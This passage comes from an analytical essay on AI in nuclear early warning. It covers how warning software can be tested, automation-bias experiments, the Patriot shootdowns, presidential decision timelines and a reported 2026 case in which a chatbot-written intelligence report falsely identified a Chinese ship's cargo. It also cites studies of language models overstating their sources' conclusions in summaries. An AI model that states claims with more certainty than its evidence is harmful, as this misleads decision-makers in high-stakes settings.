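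American officials use *left of launch* for action against missiles before they take off, because "before" is to the left on a timeline. Such action includes cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the public use of the term to a 2014 memo in which the heads of the Army and Navy recommended these methods for missile defence. A missile defence review under the first Trump administration gave attack operations a larger role.

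Some AI programmes are also meant for prediction. Rhombus Power, a California company, won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. A trade publication reported in 2024 that the company also tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. In the solicitation for its synthesis engine, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for software that finds "predictive threat behaviors", and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Wants AI System to Understand and Predict Space Threats* also describes prediction as part of the project.

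None of these documents shows that the United States uses AI to predict a nuclear attack or to choose targets for a pre-emptive strike. The New Republic infers that the country is moving toward such uses. The inference is reasonable as a warning, but a contract for strategic decisions could cover many things, and the solicitation could refer only to forecasting where a satellite will move next.

The New Republic reports that Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. Nobody can judge whether that is good without knowing what the software predicted. A program that predicted "no nuclear attack tomorrow" every day that year would have been right every time, but it would have been useless because it could never warn of an attack.

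Prediction can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that the company had identified activity at Pakistani bases that India could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This is the company's own account, but the task is more realistic than predicting a war, because bases move equipment often enough for a model to learn what routine activity looks like.

### Replay, simulation and silent running

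Engineers can test warning software in three main ways without letting it affect a real decision. They can replay old sensor data, simulate attacks, or run the software silently alongside the system in service.

If engineers have kept 20 years of archived recordings out of the training data, they can replay them all in days and count how many false tracks and real launches the software rejects. They can also replay the data from known false alarms. But the archive covers only past missiles and sensors, and its labels include any mistakes the original crews made. According to ExecutiveGov, the synthesis engine is supposed to store several years of data, which would make later replays possible.

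Simulation is the only way to test a response to a large attack. A simulated test proves little if the same simulator produced the training data, because the software may have learned patterns specific to that simulator. A better test would use attacks designed by a separate team, with simulated missiles inserted into real recordings of clouds and fires. It would also have to run on equipment separate from the live warning system, since test data caused the false alarm of November 1979.

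In *silent parallel running*, the new software receives live data and records its decisions, but the crew does not see them and nobody acts on them. Engineers then examine every case where the old and new systems disagreed. This exposes problems with current sensors that an archive would not contain. It also measures false tracks very well. If the Space Force's filter removed 80 per cent of them, one month with 6,500 events would be enough to estimate that share to within about one percentage point. The same month would contain few real launches and no attacks. Because the crew does not see the new software's output, the test also cannot measure how they would respond to it.

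A filter's benefits can therefore be clear after a month, while evidence about its rare failures remains scarce for decades. A government that bought software based on a short trial would see mostly the benefits.

Early demonstrations may reveal even less. Companies bidding for the synthesis engine must first show what it can do in an unclassified test environment, but in service it would process classified reports and sensor data, which is a distribution shift. In 2021 Hruby and Miller judged methods for testing military AI to be at a very early stage, and they wanted checks to continue for as long as a system was in use.

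### How long a clean record must be

The rule of three, used earlier for tracks, also works for time. If serious errors happen at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on *r* of about 3/*T*.

| Years without a serious error | 95% upper bound on errors a year | Longest average gap that the record can prove |
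|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 months |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.3 years |
| 30 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 300 | 0.01 | 100 years |

A serious error might be a false warning that the software creates or makes more convincing. Ten years without one would still be compatible with a rate of one per four-year presidential term. A single error in that time would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 0.47 a year. The true rate could be far lower than any of these bounds, but the record alone could not show that. The record also provides no evidence about missed attacks.

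Every software update weakens the record further. With hand-written code, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one part of the program. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights at once, so the old record applies only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. Engineers can check this by running the archived data through both versions, but versions that agree on past data may still disagree during an attack. If a strict reviewer counted only the time since the latest update, software updated yearly would never get past the first row of the table.

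Yet without updates, distribution shift would worsen as missiles and sensors changed. The Defense Innovation Unit complains that existing tools struggle to keep their models of threats current. But more frequent updates leave each version with less operating history.

### Were the old systems any better?

Nobody validated the old warning systems to this standard either, as defenders of AI can point out. NORAD counted six false displays from 1978 to 1980, or two a year, which is well above the upper bound that ten years without one would establish for a new system. The old systems have also changed repeatedly, with new satellites, computers and software, so they don't have one long record. And no one has ever tested their ability to detect a full nuclear attack.

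A new system should therefore have to be better than the old one, but not perfect. A filter could plausibly meet that standard for false tracks within months.

Comparing a learned model with the old systems is harder for rare failures, because engineers and crews have learned from the old systems' faults, as NORAD did after June 1980. A learned model would fail in ways that crews had not met before. Horowitz and colleagues cite airliners and nuclear power plants as places where automation has improved safety. But airlines make millions of flights a year, so regulators can learn from small faults before many people die, while nuclear warning offers far fewer such lessons.

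The reply is strongest when the new software works alongside the old checks. If a filter labels tracks but a separate radar path remains, a failure of the filter leaves the country with roughly the warning it had before. If the software replaces those checks, its unmeasured failures matter much more. The faults of the old system do little to justify removing the people and sensors that caught them.

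### Fail-safe reviews

If testing can't prove that a warning system is reliable, governments can at least look for weaknesses in how it is built and used. On 17 September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, called on all nuclear-armed states to do this for AI. Isabelle Williams made the case in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which defines *fail-safe reviews* as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

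Williams wants these reviews to cover more than nuclear command and control. AI that supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting or decision-making could affect how leaders detect a threat and interpret a warning, even if the launch system itself uses no AI. A review would need to find out where states use AI and what vulnerabilities it creates. She also argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that states can adequately test their technology.

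The closest precedent comes from the United States, where Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led a review of nuclear command and control in the early 1990s. The government later adopted measures it had identified. Congress ordered another review in the defence act for 2022. According to NTI's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review*, this one covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess an attack, and false warning was among the dangers it was meant to reduce. The fact sheet names cyber threats as the new risk and does not mention AI. The review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*.

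By early October 2026 no state appeared to have announced a review of the new kind. NTI and its partners have held workshops on fail-safe reviews with people from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. NTI says officials and experts took part, but *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from its partner the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), describes the participants as non-governmental. Neither reports that any of the five governments has started a review. Russia is not on the list, although Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, joined a 2023 appeal for every nuclear-armed state to conduct one.

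A state can review its own systems without signing a treaty or disclosing the results. This makes the proposal easier to accept than arms control, but it also means other states would have to take its word that the review was thorough.

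## How operators respond to machine assessments

When software labels a track "probably not a missile", the effect depends on whether operators accept the label or check it against the sensor data and other sites and overrule it. Some evidence of how often they choose wrongly comes from experiments in which people identify aircraft, and from the record of Patriot, an American missile-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. No one appears to have published a similar experiment with nuclear warning crews.

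### Accepting a wrong verdict and rejecting a right one

The crew does not know at the time whether the machine is right, so there are four cases for any track:

| Machine's verdict | If the crew accepts it | If the crew rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| "Missile", correctly | Launch reported | Missed attack |
| "Missile", wrongly | False warning | False track dismissed |
| "Not a missile", correctly | False track dismissed | False warning |
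| "Not a missile", wrongly | Missed attack | Launch reported |

Too much trust in a machine's assessment can cause either a false warning or a missed attack, and so can too little. Training a crew to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into *errors of commission*, in which people act on a wrong output, and *errors of omission*, in which they fail to act because the machine did not alert them. A crew that misses a launch because the filter removed it makes an error of omission.

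The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

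### What experiments have measured

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing and tail shapes, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, suggested an identification, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right and whether to describe the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing.

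Participants in the study changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every practice round right.

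But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice identifications right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The 23 per cent figure measures how often advice influenced people, so it should not be quoted as a rate of automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring errors. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

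| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice identifications correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer, teammate extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, teammate still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second row covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, do not overlap. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, mostly men, and took the test three years after the civilians. They were also much better at identifying aircraft, although the estimate adjusts for practice scores.

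The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45 per cent of the civilians', which would make it far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The cadets' rate is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer. A cadet who then kept that answer would be classed as having rejected correct advice.

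If half the advice was right and the cadets were as accurate as in practice, they would have accepted roughly half of the AI's corrections when they were right and a tenth when they were wrong. That would mean the cadets were fairly good at telling good advice from bad but still turned down a lot of help.

Crews would probably accept more of the false-track filter's mistakes than the 8.3 per cent found among the cadets. At that rate, if the filter wrongly rejected 3.6 per cent of real launches, the combined miss rate would be 0.3 per cent. But participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they received any advice, whereas an operator may see the label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while nearly every "not a missile" label would be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation bias when a system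 was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The cadet study did not test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments that did test them, in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid became more likely to miss problems the aid did not point out.

The Space Force has published one comparison between a warning operator and automation. *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a 2026 profile from DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that a specialist in a mobile missile-warning unit beat an automated task "100% of the time". According to the profile, this made reports of missile events faster and more accurate.

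The profile does not name the task or say how often she attempted it. Even if she won ten times out of ten, her long-run success rate could be as low as 74 per cent, because someone with that rate would win ten in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The Space Force chose to write about her because she stood out, so her results are weak evidence about a typical operator. They suggest only that a skilled person can sometimes improve on automation now in service.

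### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot can defend against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. It needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were based on such missiles worldwide and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado also did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, most likely because part of its equipment had lost power.

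The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Much of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

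*Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes the second shootdown. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the accidents. Commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

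Horowitz and colleagues write that humans kept the final decision to fire in both cases. That fits the Tornado case, but Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case contradicts it, because the officer did not know or did not remember that the order would fire a missile.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the warning | Criteria too broad | Interference created a false track |
| Other equipment problems | No reply from the aircraft; battery short of communications and one set of identification codes | None in Hawley's account |
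| Crew procedure | Engage early and trust the system | Preparing launchers while in automatic mode |
| What might have prevented it | Narrower criteria, a working reply or a short wait | Making readiness and firing separate orders |

Better software could have removed the errors in the first row, but the crews' procedures turned those errors into shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were a poor match for the war in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack better. They still had benefits in Iraq, where the board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

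After the war, the Army began teaching operators to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as planned. He doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system, and argues that one operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Nuclear warning crews control no weapons, and several people stand between them and a launch order. Patriot is therefore better evidence of how crews come to believe a display than of how likely a mistaken launch is. But as in the F/A-18 case, commanders in nuclear warning take precautions before they have confirmed an attack.

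### When alarms become rare

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence at Fort Bliss asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A filter that removes false tracks adds to the boredom because it leaves crews with fewer tracks to assess.

Crews would also get less practice at dismissing alarms. In 1979 and early 1980, the command posts held about eight conferences a month over possible threats. If AI prevented 80 per cent of these conferences and five crews shared the rest, each crew would deal with one about every three months.

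Some evidence suggests that unused skills fade. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills Patriot officers needed to track everything in the air "have atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. The choice of training caused that loss, so filtering might not have the same effect if crews kept practising in simulators.

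The warnings that remain after filtering will look more credible, and to some extent they should. If a filter removes 80 per cent of false warnings and no real ones, the odds that any remaining warning is real rise fivefold. But if those odds were 1 to 10,000 before, they are now 1 to 2,000, and the warning is still almost certainly false. A crew that has not seen a false warning for a year might easily give it more weight than those odds justify.

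People also miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

Professionals make the same kind of error. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers, but only 12 per cent when they examined the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

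Part of this effect is reasonable. If the base rate is *b* and the two kinds of error are equally bad, a searcher should report a target only when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

(1 − *b*) / *b*.

At a base rate of 50 per cent, the evidence only has to be slightly more probable with a target than without one to make a target more likely than not. At 1 per cent, it has to be more than 99 times as probable, so even a perfect reasoner would miss more of the faint targets. In missile warning, a missed attack and a false alarm are not equally bad, and the threshold would change depending on how bad each error is.

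If a filter removes 80 per cent of false tracks, real launches become about five times as common among the tracks a crew still examines, so the low-prevalence effect should weaken slightly there. It should become much stronger among the rejected tracks, where perhaps one in 27,000 is real. Operators who look through the rejected tracks are therefore likely to miss the rare real launch, which weakens the case for labelling these tracks instead of hiding them. An ICBM's bright plume should be easier to spot than a small tumour, though, so the hospital figures may overstate the problem.

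Filtering reduces *alarm fatigue*, in which people who get many false alarms respond to fewer alarms or respond more slowly. In a 1995 experiment on alarms of varying reliability, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people's response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. Warning crews cannot ignore tracks this way because they have to assess each one, but a crew that gets a new track every seven minutes may check each less thoroughly.

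Frequent false alarms do not necessarily make crews more careful. CBS News quoted a reporter who had travelled with Patriot units in 2003 and said their computers kept showing missiles that did not exist. Operators wondered whether the targets were real. But Patriot crews in general evidently did not have enough doubt to prevent the shootdowns, perhaps because they were trained to trust the system and had so little time.

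The evidence favours filtering for the crew at the sensor site. There are many false tracks, so removing them makes real launches a larger share of what the crew examines, and tests and space launches give the crew regular practice at recognising rockets. Further up the chain, where false warnings are already rare, the greater danger is probably people believing the next one too readily. There is less evidence for this, and it comes mainly from the Patriot missile system and from studies in which people relied more on consistently accurate systems.

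Exercises could replace some of the lost practice. Airport X-ray machines add pictures of weapons to images of real bags to keep screeners alert, and a warning system could add simulated tracks in the same way. Running the drills on separate equipment would keep simulated tracks out of the live system, but the crew would then know it was a drill, which would make the practice less realistic.

### What the display should show

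Horowitz and colleagues argue that the Soviet display in the 1983 false alarm encouraged automation bias. The screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", a siren sounded, and the system rated the alert at its highest confidence level, although the satellite had measured only a flash of light. They argue that if the display had reported a "flash", the officer could have seen more easily how much the computer had inferred.

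The argument is plausible because each word on such a display can hide a different mistake. The system may have mistaken a flash for a rocket, or a rocket for part of an attack. In June 1980, a display that included the measurements would have shown 2,020 missiles beside a sensor count of zero. But Horowitz and colleagues did not test their proposal, and they acknowledge that a crew would need an extra step to interpret a measurement. Petrov doubted the alarm despite the wording, and a less experienced officer might also misread a bare measurement of a real launch.

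A compromise would be to show the measurement first and the software's interpretation beside it, along with which sensors support that interpretation and which have not yet reported. The crew can read "Bright source, not moving, no radar coverage yet" almost as quickly as "launch", and can see from it what to check next.

Confidence scores are another way to discourage blind trust, and experiments suggest that people use them. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested teammate as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, people who did well during practice changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent for a less tested one. However, these labels described the adviser's general record, and the researchers gave wrong advice under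 both, so the results show that people respond to a statement of confidence even when it is misleading.

A confidence score for each case is closer to what a warning crew would see. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested such scores by having people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 2020). The scores helped people judge when to trust the AI, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A likely reason is that rejecting a doubtful prediction helps only if the person knows something the AI does not. A warning crew could get such knowledge from a separate radar display or by telephoning the sensor site.

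Explaining an AI's recommendations has worked less well. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which similarly found that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently.

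One such design for a warning crew would record the operator's own judgement before showing the machine's, as the aircraft experiments did. The system could do this routinely for a sample of tracks, which would also reveal whether operators were losing their skill. It would slow the crew during a real alarm, and the studies described here did not measure how long an independent judgement takes or how many mistakes it prevents in missile warning.

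## Whether faster summaries give leaders more time to decide

Once warning crews report an attack, commanders have to explain it to the president, who has a few minutes to choose a response. Supporters of AI hope software will gather and summarise the evidence sooner, leaving the president more of those minutes to decide. Whether it does depends on which steps the software shortens and how people use the time it saves.

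### A budget in minutes

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for an American response to a Russian missile attack. Blair did not discuss AI, so the last column is a rough estimate of what software could add.

| Step | Minutes after launch | What software could save |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the plume | 0–1 | Almost nothing |
| Crews assess the detection | 1–4 | Up to 3 minutes |
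| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | Some, if the delay is in connecting calls |
| Commander briefs the president | 9–10 | Seconds |
| Radars detect the missiles | 10–15 | Nothing until there is an echo |
| President deliberates | 10–17 | Nothing |
| Officers authenticate and send the order | 17–20 | Perhaps a minute |
| Launch crews check it and prepare missiles | 20–22 | Little, without removing human checks |
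| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | Nothing |

The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. The president therefore has at most seven minutes, ending at minute 17.

Computers already account for very little of this time. The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 solicitation for a synthesis engine allows five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, with a goal of two seconds. Reaching the goal would save three seconds, less than 1 per cent of the president's seven minutes. The crew presumably spends most of its three minutes checking the detection. Software can save those minutes only if it speeds up the checks or the crew does fewer of them.

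Other estimates of the president's decision time vary widely. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives "at best 2-3 minutes". In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, Blair himself said roughly six minutes, and NTI cites an estimate of at most twelve. When Marsh added the conferences to her model, a president who did not wait for radar had 20.5 minutes.

Three differences account for the 13.5-minute gap between Marsh's and Blair's timings, and most of that gap has nothing to do with warning. Blair allows ten minutes for carrying out the order, while Marsh allows three. He also gets the missiles out by minute 27 instead of minute 30, and his briefing ends three and a half minutes later than hers. These timings are all on paper, and a real president might be asleep or on a plane.

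In Marsh's model, a president who waits for the slowest radar confirmation has 17.5 minutes left. The conferences take place during the wait, so software that finished the earlier assessment three minutes sooner would not add to those 17.5 minutes.

### Why speed could help

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI can find patterns in sensor data faster than people can, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, in both exercises and real events. Three more minutes might allow the Secretary of State to join before the president has to decide.

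A good summary might help even if it saved no time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* was written at the request of Congress by Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre. They recommend better tools for presenting critical information to the president, to be used alongside the voice conference. They treat reducing time pressure as a means to better decisions, and list information overload and groupthink among the other causes of mistakes. They also describe leaders going back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses. A display that updated as each sensor reported would suit that process better than a single early briefing.

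In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) argues that NORAD's computers already spare leaders most of the overload by passing assessments up the chain in stages, so AI might bring only incremental improvements.

### How people could spend three saved minutes

Suppose software saves three minutes in the first part of Blair's timeline, so the briefing could end at minute 7 instead of minute 10. The time of radar detection still depends on the missiles' flight, and in the slow case it is minute 15.

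| Use of the three minutes | Briefing ends | Decision due | Minutes to decide | Minutes left after the radar report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing saved | 10 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| President deliberates longer | 7 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| Crew checks for longer | 10 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| Planners bring the decision forward | 7 | 14 | 7 | None |

If the president gets the three minutes saved, they all come before the radar report. The president can use them to ask questions and get advice, but also hears about the attack when there is less evidence. A president who feels ready after seven minutes could give the order at minute 14, before the arrival of radar data that might contradict the satellites.

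If the crew gets the minutes saved, leaders are briefed no sooner, but the warning they receive is better. The crew could use the time to call the sensor sites, the check that exposed the false attack warning of November 1979. This seems the best use of time saved early in the chain, though no measure of the system's speed would show the benefit.

The last row is the dangerous one. The president has as long to decide as before, but the radar report comes a minute after the decision, too late to correct a false alarm. In the earlier example with two sensors, a radar that detected nothing cut the odds of an attack about tenfold.

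Planners have a motive to move the decision earlier, because an earlier order gives the missiles more time to escape. Plans that rely on a fast decision have some precedent. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a 1968 history of the Strategic Air Command suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles, and options to launch under attack later became part of the official war plan. A critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but objected to a policy that required a president to do so. This precedent does not show that planners would use minutes saved by better software to move the decision earlier. There is also no direct evidence that Russia or China would shorten their own timelines in response, although they might if they expected American missiles to leave sooner.

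Saving time after the decision would help the president more, because it would move the deadline later and leave more time to consider the radar evidence. But the steps after the decision exist partly to stop mistaken orders. Blair writes that he knew of a case in which Strategic Command retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. Faster transmission would have left less time to catch that mistake.

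### What a summary leaves out

A summary can be accurate and still leave out the detail that would have prompted a question. Suppose one satellite reports twelve missiles, another reports nine, and radar cannot yet confirm either count. "Twelve missiles inbound, medium confidence" is a fair summary, but the president would not know to ask why the second satellite reported three fewer.

People leave out such details too. In Blair's timeline, the early-warning teams reduce their first assessment to no, medium or high confidence. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". The case against AI summaries therefore depends on whether language models omit more doubts than officers do, or omit them in ways that are harder to notice.

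The closest measurements come from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Even when asked for accuracy, most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals did, for example by turning a finding about one group of patients into a general claim. Three of the models did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an over-broad claim.

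These rates do not transfer directly to warning messages, which are shorter and more standardised than scientific papers, and newer models may do better. They do suggest checking whether a summary states a claim with more certainty than its source. A model that changes "one satellite reports missiles" to "there are missiles" can mislead a president without inventing anything.

Losses also accumulate when one summary feeds another. If each summary drops a given caveat 26 per cent of the time, and the evidence passes through three summaries before it reaches the president, the caveat survives with probability

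0.74³ ≈ 0.41.

At a 73 per cent loss rate, it would survive 2 per cent of the time. This assumes that the three losses are independent and that nobody goes back to the original data.

Engineers could test for this before a crisis by planting disagreements in simulated sensor reports and counting how many reach the final summary. They could also have the software fill in a form instead of writing a paragraph, which would make the summary harder to misread, though less pleasant to read. The form would have fields for sensors that disagree and sensors that have not reported, so an empty field would be visible.

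### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report claimed it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Their account rests on four unnamed sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst in a special operations command had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the ship's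 manifest originated, did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Lillis and Cohen report that the analyst used AI twice. First, a chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI to put that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, a format officers are used to trusting. The second step may have mattered as much as the first, because the format gave readers no reason to suspect that the conclusion came from a chatbot. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

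This incident involved no missile warning or sensor report of an attack. Officials caught the mistake because they had time to go back to the underlying intelligence, and a president with seven minutes to decide could hardly do the same.

Older intelligence officials also told CNN that AI had put pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports faster, which left more room for mistakes. This is anecdotal, but it is the closest thing to evidence that an organisation will use the time saved by faster tools to report earlier instead of checking for longer.

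### What pledges of human control cover

People made every decision in the ship episode, so a promise to keep humans in control would not have prevented it. The best-known such promise dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Messmer describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions and suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states. The White House's wording was narrower. It covered only the decision itself, so it would still allow a president to decide after reading a summary written by software.

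American law and policy have a similar gap. The president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and military advisers must transmit and carry out the order. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. This protects the steps after the decision but does not address how the president came to believe an attack was under way.

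In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration came closer by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. That could cover a briefing, but an officer could arguably satisfy it by approving a machine-written summary without opening the sensor data. One of CNN's sources made a similar complaint about targeting, saying there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

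A pledge that covered summaries would have to be much more specific. It could require AI-written text to be labeled, and an officer to check each claim against the source data before the text went up the chain of command. These rules would not need a treaty, but following them would use up some of the time the software had saved.

### An adviser that argues the alarm is false

Sankaran proposes that AI look for evidence that an alarm is false and present it to leaders who are expecting the worst, rather than summarise the evidence for an attack. He would train the algorithm on past false alarms.

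There have been too few false alarms to train an AI adviser well, and there has been no real attack to compare them with. A good record wouldn't show that the adviser could tell the two apart, since one that classified every warning as a false alarm would have been right every time so far.

The value of a language model that looks for objections to an attack warning depends on how often it would find an equally strong objection when the attack is real. Suppose it finds one in 95 per cent of false alarms. If it would also find one in half of real attacks, the objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and a leader who thought an attack was as likely as not should lower the probability from 50 to about 34 per cent. If it would find one in only 5 per cent of real attacks, the leader should lower the probability to 5 per cent. A model that can argue for any conclusion is probably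 closer to the first case.

The adviser would be more useful if it raised only objections that someone could check, such as a test running on the same network or an announced launch from that site. Simple rules could find many of these, as with the equipment monitors. The search could run while the crew did its own work, so leaders would only need time to read the result.

Sankaran's historical examples also show that more information does not always lead to restraint. During the Able Archer exercise in 1983, Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended against raising American readiness even though parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". An AI adviser might have confirmed his choice if it had explained Soviet fears, but it might have reversed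 his choice if it had reported only the Soviet preparations.

Chambers and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that a president might fail to act in time because the assessment does not inspire enough confidence. A persuasive adviser could cause that mistake during a real attack.

### Retaliating only after proof

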